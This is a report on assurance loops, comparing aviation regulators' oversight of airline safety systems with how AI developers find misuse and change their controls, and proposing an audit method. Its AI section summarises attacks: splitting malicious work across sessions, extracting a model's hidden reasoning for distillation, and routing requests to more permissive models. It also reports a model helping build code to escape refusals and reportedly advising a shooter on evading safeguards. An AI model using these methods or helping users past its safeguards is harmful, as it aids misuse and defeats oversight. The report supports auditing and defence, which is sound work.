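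The US Transportation Department's inspector general reviewed the FAA's oversight of Southwest Airlines in 2020. As Worthington and colleagues recount, the inspector general interviewed 46 FAA staff who oversaw the airline, and 28 of them (61 per cent) raised concerns about its safety culture. FAA managers said they could not consider those concerns when deciding on approvals because the airline otherwise met the technical requirements. The inspector general also found that the FAA had given inspectors no guidance on how to review an airline's risk assessments or evaluate its culture.

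The approvals were therefore a poor guide to what FAA staff thought of Southwest. The staff may have been wrong, since colleagues in one office can share a mistaken impression. But a grade is less useful if the evaluator has to leave out relevant evidence because the form or the rule has no place for it. The inspector general reported on the FAA's oversight of United Airlines in February 2026, and comparing the two reports would be a good way to judge whether inspectors now have better guidance.

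### Whether better grades go with fewer accidents

No published study appears to have compared airlines' grades on the four-grade scale with their later accident records. The closest studies compare other measures of SMS activity with safety outcomes.

In *Measuring safety in aviation*, Kaspers, Karanikas and colleagues (2017) searched data from seven European airlines for monotonic relations, in which one measure consistently rises or falls as another rises. They found few between SMS processes and safety outcomes, and some of those contradicted each other. They concluded that assuming an airline becomes safer the more it does with its SMS has limited value.

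The result is a reason to avoid confident claims, but it doesn't prove that an SMS has no effect. With seven airlines, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the analysis could have missed a moderate link. When researchers test many pairs of measures, about one in twenty will look significant by chance, which could explain some of the contradictions.

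Karanikas and colleagues hoped to test whether scores on their questionnaire predicted safety performance, but the 18 companies did not supply enough data. Their literature review, *How does aviation industry measure safety performance*, reports that the industry has developed many measures of safety processes without thoroughly testing whether they are valid, reliable and practical.

Accidents are so rare that it would be hard to show, even with a good study, that airlines with better grades are safer. Suppose 20 airlines are graded "effective" and 20 are graded "operating", and each airline makes 50,000 flights a year, for a total of a million flights per group. If the "effective" group really is twice as safe, with one accident per million flights against two, it will average one accident a year and the other group will average two.

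In any one year, there is a 39 per cent chance that the better group will have at least as many accidents as the worse one. Over five years the chance is still 12 per cent. Even the average five-year result, five accidents against ten, would not be statistically significant, because two equally safe groups would produce a split at least that uneven about 30 per cent of the time. An individual airline's record is even weaker evidence, because an airline in the worse group has a 61 per cent chance of going five years without an accident, compared with 78 per cent for one in the better group.

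An airline's grade may also well change within five years, and the airlines in the two groups would differ in aircraft, routes and weather. The regulator's actions would make the comparison even less reliable, because it may lower an airline's grade because of an accident, or give a poorly graded airline extra attention that prevents one.

One alternative is to count incidents, which are less serious than accidents. Kaspers, Karanikas and colleagues (2019) point out in *How does aviation industry measure safety performance?* that incidents and accidents are both rare compared with the number of flights, so measuring outcomes alone is not enough. Incident counts also rise when staff become more willing to report, so an airline with an improving SMS could appear to be getting less safe.

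A national accident rate also can't show whether the regulator has correctly told good systems from bad ones. Transport Canada's *Background* explains that the regulator turned to SMS because the accident rate had stopped falling, so more flights would mean more accidents unless something changed. A later fall in the rate would be encouraging, but new aircraft could be responsible, since Transport Canada credits much of the earlier improvement to new technology. The *Background* gives a reason for adopting SMS, but no independent evidence of how well inspectors have assessed these systems.

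A more practical test would use a frequent event that someone other than the airline can count. In the oil cap example, inspectors could check several hundred caps, unannounced, at airlines with different grades for verifying risk controls. If loose caps were as common at airlines graded "effective" as at those with lower grades, the authority would have good reason to doubt its grading. This would test only one control, but it could produce a result within a year.

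### Team evaluations and calibration

Discussion between inspectors can correct some errors, such as when one inspector missed a record that a colleague read, or misunderstood a definition. The SMART scheme for several users could serve as a model. Managers and safety staff each complete the questionnaire and explain their answers. Independent analysts compare the results, and the differences are then discussed in a workshop.

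But raters can agree after discussion and still be wrong. When agreement among the three raters in the FAA study rose from 51 to 88 per cent, they may have persuaded each other with good reasons, or the most confident may have prevailed. Nor can a team correct an error that all its members share, such as trusting the safety department's account. A team evaluating an SMS should write down individual grades before it meets and keep them afterwards, so that the authority accumulates data on agreement, which nobody has published.

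Managers could measure how much inspectors differ across an authority by giving twenty of them the same file of evidence and comparing their grades. The FAA study has already shown that written scenarios can be used this way. The exercise would expose vague definitions and unusually generous inspectors, but it would not test whether an inspector can find the right evidence on a real visit, because the organisers would already have gathered it.

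### Training and testing inspectors

SM ICG's *Guide to the Safety Management System Inspector Competency Assessment Tool* (2024) describes a spreadsheet for deciding whether an inspector is ready to evaluate an SMS alone. An experienced evaluator takes the trainee on a real evaluation and watches for behaviours under two competencies, systems thinking and risk management. One behaviour is determining whether an organisation's processes for continuous improvement are effective. For each subject covered, the evaluator notes any behaviour that was unsatisfactory or that they had no chance to observe.

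The spreadsheet converts the results into ratings from 1 to 5, where 2 is borderline. To pass, a trainee needs an overall rating of at least 2 in each competency, with no more than a fifth of its behaviours rated 2 or below. That allows two such behaviours in systems thinking and one in risk management. This limit is the stricter condition, since a trainee who meets it will normally have an overall rating above 2. Trainees who pass with weak spots must take remedial action, such as more training or another observed evaluation.

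The tool should help with weak systems thinking, because a trainee who treats every indicator as a separate box to tick will fail on it. It would also have given the inspectors at Southwest practice in reviewing risk assessments, which they lacked.

Its main limitation is that the trainee is measured against the experienced evaluator's own judgement. If that evaluator is generous, the trainee may learn to be generous too and receive good marks for it. The evaluator also has to assess the organisation and the trainee at the same time, and could miss things in both. A simple improvement would be for the two to grade the SMS separately before comparing notes.

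### Using safety culture as a cross-check

The expert panel learned much about Boeing by asking employees whether they understood and trusted the system. SM ICG (2025) published guidance to help inspectors do something similar. The guidance links statements in the SMS evaluation tool to questions in a separate tool for assessing safety culture. For example, an inspector grading management commitment can look up related questions about how the company investigates events and whether staff report problems anonymously.

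Most of the culture questions come in matching versions for managers and the workforce, and a gap between their answers is itself evidence. If managers at the regional airline believe that safety improvements are effective while the ground staff describe the same blind spot year after year, the inspector knows to examine that blind spot next.

SM ICG acknowledges that measuring culture is subjective and that culture can vary between occupational groups and countries. It suggests that linking culture to survey results and reported incidents will make the evaluation more objective, but this is optimistic because survey answers are also opinions, as the Dutch squadron's were, and the number of reports depends on people's willingness to report. If one inspector uses the same interviews to grade the SMS and the culture, a misleading interview will distort both grades, so agreement between them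 does not confirm either. Comparing the grades is most useful when different people collect the evidence, and when the grades conflict.

The FAA considered using surveys or a separate culture assessment but decided to assess culture through its existing inspection forms. Its researchers expected a separate assessment to take more effort and happen only occasionally. Routine questions will reveal concerns sooner, but in less depth than 250 interviews would.

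### Standards, records and staffing

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the FAA regularly audited Boeing's manufacturing more than 50 times a year. But the agency had no clear standards for what the audits should cover, discarded inspection records after five years and did not always use past findings to plan the next inspections. Even if it had done more audits, and each had been competent, it would still have struggled to notice the same failure recurring.

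To address this, the NTSB recommends that the FAA improve how it records and tracks recurring problems, keep records for longer than five years, and train inspectors to recognise repeated failures. It also recommends that, when planning the next year's oversight, inspectors assess whether the manufacturer's corrective actions from the previous year worked. These changes would help an inspector see that a company had closed the same kind of case ten times, but working out why the problem kept coming back would still take technical knowledge and judgement.

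The NTSB also asked the FAA to convene an independent panel on safety culture at Boeing's commercial aircraft business. Outsiders are less likely to defend an earlier acceptance or to have grown used to a company's habits. Hollinger, Baker and Morell (2021), in *Evaluating Safety Management Effectiveness*, argue that evaluators should be independent of the area they evaluate, and that a compliance audit shows only which criteria an organisation meets at the time. Their paper also advertises evaluation services from MITRE, the research organisation where Hollinger worked, but the Boeing case supports their argument. Independent panels are expensive. An authority could not send one to every airline for a year, so it would have to reserve such reviews for large organisations or for grades it had reason to doubt.

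Staffing determines whether inspectors have time to do any of this. In the FAA field test, inspectors at the offices that manage large operators each oversaw 1.1 certificate holders on average, while those at district and other offices oversaw 18.5. The second group's operators are usually smaller, but an inspector with 18 of them will find it hard to trace several cases at each, interview the night shift and return to see whether a new control worked, and will be tempted to rely on documents. Extra staff would relieve that pressure, but at Boeing the FAA was already auditing about once a week, and more inspectors working from the same incomplete records could have missed the same pattern.

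## What AI developers record about misuse and what an outsider can see

AI developers run something close to an assurance loop. Software or staff detect misuse, investigators work out what happened, and the company may then change a risk control to make the same misuse harder. Developers' misuse reports include a good deal about the early steps but much less about changes to risk controls.

### How the loop maps onto a developer

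Most published findings begin with monitoring. Developers run classifiers, automated filters that flag or block harmful requests and answers. In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how investigators traced the block to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where the company does not offer its models.

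Other findings come from outside the company. Users can report what they see, researchers report weaknesses they discover, and developers warn one another about attackers. Police and journalists sometimes learn of a problem before the developer does.

The table sets the parts of the loop beside the airline with the oil caps.

| Part of the loop | Airline | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of data | Spot checks, audits, pilots' reports | Classifiers, account monitoring, user reports, outside researchers, police, other developers |
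| People who assess | Safety staff and managers | Threat investigators, policy staff, outside specialists |
| Staff do not follow a control | One mechanic signs in both places | A reviewer closes a flagged case without reading it |
| A control does not work | A cap passes the check with its latch open | A classifier misses a harmful project split across many conversations |
| Changed control | A redesigned latch check | A new classifier, further model training, an access limit or a new rule for calling the police |

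Diagnosing the cause of a failure matters as much for AI misuse as for aircraft maintenance. Anthropic describes an Iranian user who built surveillance malware with its model, Claude. The model refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over later sessions. Training the model to refuse open requests more firmly would not fix that weakness, just as reminding mechanics to look harder at a cap does not help if they can't see its latch.

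Monitoring can also miss some misuse. Some business customers use Claude under zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep the content of conversations. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide what its customers were asking. The developer is then like the airline that checks caps only at its home base while contractors open most of them elsewhere.

### Banning an account and changing a control

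A developer can respond to misuse by banning the account, which affects one customer, or by changing a control, which affects later users. An auditor can tell the two apart by asking whether a different person who tried the same thing next month would face a new obstacle.

Bans alone often achieve little against organised users. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts Chinese AI companies were using to copy its models' abilities, new accounts replaced them within hours. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. In a campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, the operators lost a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and quickly moved their traffic to a second pool.

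Some responses fall between banning an account and changing a control. After banning a Moscow procurement manager who was using Claude to get round European trade controls, Anthropic added monitoring to detect any attempt by that user to open new accounts. This may do nothing to stop other people who try the same thing. In many cases, Anthropic also says that it "incorporated" its findings into its safeguards, which could mean anything from retraining a classifier to adding a note to an investigator's file.

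A ban is sometimes the right final response to a misuse finding. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published material was original work by local employees who apparently did not know who employed them. A tighter filter on ChatGPT would not have stopped those employees from writing. An auditor should still expect a record of why OpenAI decided that its existing controls were adequate.

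### What the 2026 reports disclose

Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage to dating scams. The report lists several changes that apply to later users. The company launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development after finding, among others, a group in Yemen writing guidance software for rockets. Anthropic also changed how its newest models handle their own reasoning.

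Anthropic had already done a broader analysis in June, similar to the trend analysis an airline does on its safety reports. An analysis of hundreds of cases is a better basis for redesigning a control than any single ban. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that dangerous users now stood out by their ability to coordinate AI tools into a larger operation, rather than by technical skill. The company says it then updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users and extended its other detection tools to cover the warning signs it had found.

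OpenAI discloses misuse in separate posts and periodic reports. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) centers on case studies, including romance scams and covert influence operations. To learn what changed, a reader has to combine such reports with later product announcements and letters to governments.

Google describes its changes in more general terms. In February 2026 it announced that it had disabled accounts and strengthened its security controls and its Gemini models (Google, 2026). Later that year it listed classifiers, protections inside the model and account closures as its ways of limiting abuse. These statements support a grade of "present" for the process that turns findings into changed controls. They show account closures in operation, but they do not link a particular finding to a particular change. Its latest report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG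 AI Threat Tracker* (2026), appeared on 16 November.

### Three cases and the grades they support

**Stolen reasoning at OpenAI.** Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI encrypts those steps because a rival could train its own model on them, a form of copying called distillation. OpenAI treats this as a safety problem as well as a commercial one, since the copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

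Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July 2026. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern, and by 28 July, when it says it stopped the campaign, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. The attackers copied encrypted reasoning out of one conversation, then asked the model in another conversation to decrypt it and write it out. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that nobody broke the encryption itself.

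OpenAI banned the accounts, fixed the bug that let users move reasoning between conversations, tightened sign-up and expanded its network monitoring. In November it described further safeguards in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (webindia123, 2026) reports that far fewer of OpenAI's own test attacks succeeded against its newest model than against an earlier one.

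This is good evidence of an "operating" loop, because OpenAI identified a specific weakness and changed the control that had failed. Rating the loop "effective" would require evidence from real attacks, or from testers who do not work for OpenAI. Outside researchers reported a similar flaw in August, after the campaign had ended. Johnson gives no date for the fix, so it is unclear whether the researchers found the original bug before OpenAI repaired it or a variant that survived the repair.

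OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to deal with this problem, so an auditor should not assume that it works as hard on misuse that harms only third parties.

Anthropic's content classifier blocked every exchange connected with the chikungunya grant application, but its access controls did not keep the virology platform out. The platform hid its location by routing traffic through the United States, and its developers held accounts through unofficial resellers.

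In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed other AI companies and governments. The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, and had programmed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of that code, which the developers had described as a fix for excessive refusals.

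Anthropic says it is still banning related accounts and working the findings into new measures. It concludes that safe access to advanced biology will require checks on users and institutions, and some data retention. The diagnosis is sensible, but the company names no new access control that followed from the case. Elsewhere in the report it describes identity checks for accounts that show signs of resale, which might help, but it does not connect them to this platform. The published evidence supports only a grade of "present" for the step from finding to changed control, though Anthropic's internal records might justify a higher one.

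**The Tumbler Ridge shooting.** In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios of gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. They decided the case did not meet the company's criteria for telling the police, but OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

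Both the criteria for police referrals and the account ban had failed. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI said it had made the criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, means and time. It also said it had brought in mental health and behavioural experts, and that it would now refer the banned account to the police. The Canadian Press (2026) reports that the shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police released her name. The company promised to improve its detection of returning users.

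CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, objected that OpenAI had not yet provided a plan for meeting its commitments. OpenAI later said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

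The referrals support a grade of "operating" for the new criteria but, like a count of safety reports, they don't show that the criteria are "effective". To judge that, an auditor would need to know how many referrals the police considered useful and which dangerous users the criteria still missed.

| Case | Change the company describes | Grade supported | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, stolen reasoning | Bug fixed; sign-up and monitoring tightened; further safeguards added | Operating | No independent evidence that extraction fell |
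| Anthropic, virology platform | Findings feeding into unnamed new measures | Present | No named access control, and the operator returned |
| OpenAI, Tumbler Ridge | Looser criteria for police referrals | Operating | No breakdown or baseline for the referrals |

These grades are based on what the companies have published about single cases, so they are weak evidence of how well the companies' loops work as a whole. Anthropic calls its cases the most notable and novel it has found, so they are not a random sample. Anthropic also deserves some credit for reporting that the virology platform came back, because a company that published only its successes might get better grades from an outside reader.

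### Which changes an outsider could verify

An outsider can check a few of these changes by using the product. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes one in OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software uses its models. If a user edits an earlier message, the API now discards the reasoning that followed it. Any developer with an account could test this. Developers could also test Anthropic's "preserved thinking", introduced with its Fable 5.1 model, which prevents new API accounts from altering the messages that come before Claude's reasoning.

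A visible change may address a different weakness from the one an attacker used. Preserved thinking stops users from editing a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek instead saved the coded reference that stands in for Claude's reasoning, opened a new session and got the model to turn the reference back into text. Anthropic says only that it is "introducing new methods" against such tactics. An outsider who confirmed that preserved thinking works would still not know whether the second method still works.

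An outsider can partly test OpenAI's new limits on violent content. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. A researcher who had kept answers from before the change could compare them with new ones. Without those earlier answers, a cautious reply is weak evidence of a change, because the model may have replied the same way before.

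Anthropic's weapons classifiers are harder to check. A tester would have to send requests that look like weapons development, which could get the account banned, and a refusal might come from the model's training instead of the new classifier. Other changes can't be seen from outside at all, such as ChatGPT's criteria for calling the police and its monitoring for returning users.

Even when an outsider can confirm a change, something other than the misuse finding may have caused it. OpenAI could have planned long before July to discard reasoning after edits. Only internal records can connect the finding to the change, such as a case file that mentions the weakness and a later design decision that cites the case.

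New controls can also create new risks, and SM ICG's evaluators look for these in aviation. O'Shei argues that users of AI agents need to see a model's reasoning because it often gives the first sign that an automated task is going wrong. If OpenAI hides more of that reasoning to make copying harder, customers may take longer to notice that an agent is failing. An auditor should ask whether the company considered this risk before making the change.

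### What safety frameworks promise

The large developers publish safety frameworks that set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they apply at each threshold. These frameworks are the closest equivalent to an airline's SMS manual, and they include some commitments to reassess after misuse.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for the company to show that it would promptly find and fix jailbreaks in models under its stricter safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request that gets past a model's safeguards. The policy also called for Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that the safeguards kept risk at an acceptable level. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, put more emphasis on risk reports that the company publishes every few months.

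OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 counts jailbreaks found through monitoring as one kind of evidence about how well safeguards work. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provide for revisiting threat models after a model's release and updating safeguards if necessary.

All these commitments require a company to review its position, but none sets a deadline for making a decision about a control after a given misuse finding. They also concentrate on severe harms, such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, so much ordinary misuse falls outside them. For example, Anthropic found a network of dating apps that used more than 4,700 AI personas to deceive at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A safety framework written for catastrophes would probably not require the company to reassess anything after such a finding.

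Developers revise these documents often. An auditor should judge a developer against the version in force on the date of the misuse finding, and check whether the developer later relaxed a commitment it had failed to meet.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Aviation law requires airlines to look for ineffective controls and send them back to risk management, whether or not anyone has been hurt. AI law focuses on serious incidents and general duties to manage risk.

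| Instrument | Incident reports | Duties about controls | Who can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | The European Commission, which can appoint independent experts |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The same, with causes and the company's response | Reassess the safety framework after serious incidents or near misses that cast doubt on it | The Commission's AI Office; outside evaluators for some model tests |
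| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Publish and follow a framework, and review it every year | No routine inspection; the attorney general enforces |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Publish and follow a framework | A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers |

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. Article 55 requires them to assess and mitigate those risks and to report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through its API or source code, and order a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. The Commission could ask for the records behind a changed control, but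 the Act does not require a provider to keep a file linking each misuse finding to a decision.

A "serious incident" under the Act involves actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A blocked request for help with a virus would not qualify, and neither would most of the cases in Anthropic's report.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closer to aviation's approach because it includes near misses. It is voluntary, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and companies can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A signatory must reassess its safety framework if a serious incident or near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. It must also log each change to the framework and the reason for it. This log would be valuable to an auditor, though it would not include every adjustment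 to a classifier.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must report to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly, covering events such as harm from a catastrophic risk or a loss of control that injures someone. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

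The law also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so California's attorney general could sue a company that promises in its framework to revise its safeguards after certain kinds of misuse and then does not. A company can reduce that risk by promising less. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, much as Part 5 does for airlines.

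New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, but it does not take effect until January 2027. Neither state law, as enacted, requires developers to hire an independent auditor. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits, but the governor vetoed it. State legislatures are still considering the subject, so an auditor should check for newer requirements.

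Other laws can give outsiders access to records that AI law does not. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about Tumbler Ridge, and The Canadian Press reported in October 2026 that the company was challenging the order. OpenAI has also lost a bid to keep the shooter's chat logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*). Those logs may also help in assessing another control, ChatGPT's own safeguards. Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT advised the shooter on getting round them. If so, changing the referral criteria addressed only part of the problem.

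### Access for outside auditors

Auditors without a legal right of inspection depend on what developers agree to show them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests to a model and read its answers. White-box access extends to the model's internal workings. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how a company builds and manages the model, such as documents and the results of internal tests. An auditor needs outside-the-box access most when checking whether a misuse finding changed a control, because the evidence is in case files and records of decisions.

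*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for whole audits, ranging from a review of limited duration to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify. An auditor could use them alongside aviation's four grades, which describe how well the organisation performs, and report that a loop appeared to be "operating" based on an audit at a low assurance level.

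Outsiders have completed some narrower reviews. In October 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's argument that the company's models posed a very low risk of sabotaging their users or developer. METR examined the reasoning in a risk report, not the company's handling of misuse.

Government testers have had a closer view of the loop. In September 2025 OpenAI described its work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The American team found a way to take over sessions of an OpenAI agent, and the company says it fixed the weaknesses within one business day. The British team had access to unreleased safeguards and internal policy information, and submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the controls on biological misuse. Some of these reports led OpenAI to retrain classifiers or change how it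 enforced its rules.

In this case an outside party knew what it had reported and could test the repaired control, which put it in a much stronger position than someone reading a company's blog post. But these findings came from invited testers, and a company may respond faster to a government institute than to a warning from its own monitoring. None of these reviews followed a sample of ordinary misuse findings to see what the developer did with them.

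### Where the comparison with aviation is weak

Unlike an oil cap subject to a latch check, attackers search for ways around a control. Anthropic describes one lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, then built a larger attack on the few techniques that worked. A control that was effective in June may therefore fail in July without anyone at the company making a mistake.

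Attackers can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's Fable model because of its cyber safeguards and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. A researcher working on bird flu used Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on the others blocked the work. In both cases, misuse of the newest model could fall to zero while the users continued on other models.

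This casts more doubt on a grade of "effective" than on the loop, because an organisation whose hazards adapt has more need to notice failed controls and redesign them. The auditor should date any "effective" grade, examine all the models a developer still offers, and give weight to how quickly and accurately the developer responds.

Another difficulty is that AI models change quickly. European authorities may review an airline every two or three years. The misuse in Anthropic's September report took place over about nine months and involved several generations of its Opus models, from 4.6 to 5. A control that an auditor tested on one model might behave differently on the next. Aviation partly addresses this problem by requiring a fresh look at risks and controls after a significant change, regardless of the audit schedule. An AI auditor could apply that rule to each major release. This would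 be expensive, although some controls, such as identity checks, do not depend on the model and would not need a full review every time.

The most serious gap is the lack of a licensing inspectorate. The FAA can suspend the certificate of an airline that withholds required records, while a private auditor can only decline to sign a report. The Commission's new powers narrow the gap in Europe, but it has held them for only four months. Inspection powers don't guarantee effective oversight, as the FAA's oversight of Boeing showed, but they do settle who is entitled to see the records. In British Columbia, people were still arguing about that more than eight months after the shooting.

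A developer may also never learn what happened after a user left. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account and added detections, but the finished system runs on the agency's own computers with a different model. Anthropic can count later attempts to build such a system with Claude, but unlike an airline that can go back and count loose caps, it cannot count the people monitored through this system.

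## How to trace a misuse finding to a changed control

An auditor with access to a developer's case files can follow a misuse finding to the control it changed, or to the point where the records stop. The six-step procedure below is a proposal, not an established standard for AI audits, but most of its parts come from financial auditing and medical device inspection, where people have long had to show that a recorded problem led to a correction.

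Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). One of them, *AS 2201*, covers how to test controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that a second manager must approve large payments.

Medical device manufacturers must run a system for corrective and preventive action, which does much the same job as an assurance loop. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects these systems, and its older guide for inspectors, the Quality System Inspection Technique (QSIT), describes the checks one by one. The agency stopped using QSIT on 2 February 2026, according to FDA's *Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) Compliance Programs*. The replacement, FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), leaves more to the inspector's judgement, so QSIT is still the better model for an auditor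 who needs detailed steps.

| Step | Existing practice | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check that the log is complete | QSIT inspectors compared source records with the corrective action system | Use sources outside the developer, such as researchers and police |
| 2. Draw a sample | Financial auditors and FDA inspectors sample records | Copy the log first, and allow time for changes to happen |
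| 3. Judge what each finding called for | The FAA sorts assessments into four outcomes | Hide the developer's own diagnosis from the readers |
| 4. Trace forward to a change | Financial auditors walk a transaction through a company's systems | Continue to the version running on live servers |
| 5. Trace back from recent changes | FDA inspectors review design changes | Start from deployment records, not the log |
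| 6. Check dates, owners and reasons | QSIT inspectors sampled decisions to take no action | Apply a set test to each refusal |

### Checking that the log is complete

A developer could handle every logged finding well only because it never logs the awkward ones. QSIT inspectors looked for this problem in manufacturers by sampling records from one or two data sources, such as service records, and checking whether they had reached the corrective action system accurately and on time. FDA also had them read complaints that the manufacturer had not reported to the agency, in case any described a death, serious injury or malfunction. Auditors in the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), in which one audit serves several countries' regulators, similarly confirm that a manufacturer has identified suitable data sources and that the data are accurate, according to FDA training slides.

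The best sources for an AI audit are people who keep their own dated copies of what they told the developer. They include police forces, government testers, other AI companies and researchers who reported jailbreaks. The auditor can add internal records that a different team keeps, such as the list of banned accounts or customer support messages.

The auditor draws items at random from these sources and looks for each one in the log. An item counts as logged if an entry covers it, since a developer may sensibly merge fifty reports of one campaign into a single finding.

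If every item turns up, a simple formula limits how many others could be missing. Suppose a share *p* of all the items is missing from the log. The chance that *n* random items all turn up is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 30 items the bound is 9.5 per cent, and with 59 it is 4.95 per cent. An auditor who finds all 59 items in the log can be 95 per cent confident that it is missing fewer than 5 per cent of the items in those sources.

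FDA's *Sampling Plans*, the tables that accompanied QSIT, are a little stricter. They require 35 records without a failure for a limit of 10 per cent, and 72 for 5 per cent. Those numbers fit the same formula with 0.025 in place of 0.05. The auditor can defend either version if they choose it before looking at the records. If one record fails, the FDA table requires 52 records to support the 10 per cent limit.

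The FDA also warns inspectors that no violation is acceptable just because it is rare, since the tables only indicate how common a problem might be. Likewise, an auditor should not dismiss a missing finding about a nerve agent, for example, because few findings are missing. The bound also applies only to the sources the auditor used, so it doesn't cover misuse that nobody noticed.

### Drawing the sample

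The auditor should take a dated copy of the log, number the entries and draw the random numbers personally, so that nobody at the developer can clean up the chosen files in advance. The sample period should end a few months before the audit. Otherwise the sample will include findings that the developer has not yet had time to act on.

An older PCAOB text lists three things that determine the sample size for testing controls: the rate of failure the auditor can tolerate, the rate the auditor expects, and the acceptable risk of trusting a control too much. An auditor of AI misuse findings also has to consider what share of the findings call for a changed control, because many do not. If only a third do, a sample of 60 findings will yield about 20 useful cases, and an auditor who wants 59 will need a sample of about 177.

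Under QSIT, inspectors were to choose records at random whenever possible. Under the FDA's 2026 programme, they select records according to the risks of the product and their own professional knowledge. An auditor of AI misuse findings needs both methods. The random sample gives a fair estimate of how often the loop works, and a hand-picked group covers the most dangerous cases. The auditor should keep the two sets of results separate, because combining them would distort that estimate. If the log contains only twenty findings on biological weapons, the auditor can read them all, as FDA inspectors could when a set had about thirty records or fewer.

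### Judging what each finding called for

Next, two readers who know the subject each decide independently what each sampled finding called for. They choose among the four outcomes of an aviation assessment: the controls worked, staff did not follow a control, a control was ineffective, or a new hazard appeared. Only the last two call for a return to risk management.

The readers see the evidence of misuse and a description of the controls in force at the time. A colleague removes the developer's diagnosis, the reason for closure and any mention of later changes, because a reader who has seen "user banned, no further issue" will find it harder to notice that a classifier failed.

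Financial auditing offers a useful way to tell whether a control is ineffective or staff aren't following it. Under AS 2201, a test of *design effectiveness* asks whether a control would achieve its purpose if competent people with the right authority operated it as prescribed. A test of *operating effectiveness* asks whether they do operate it that way. (Operating effectiveness is therefore closer to "operating" on the aviation scale than to "effective".)

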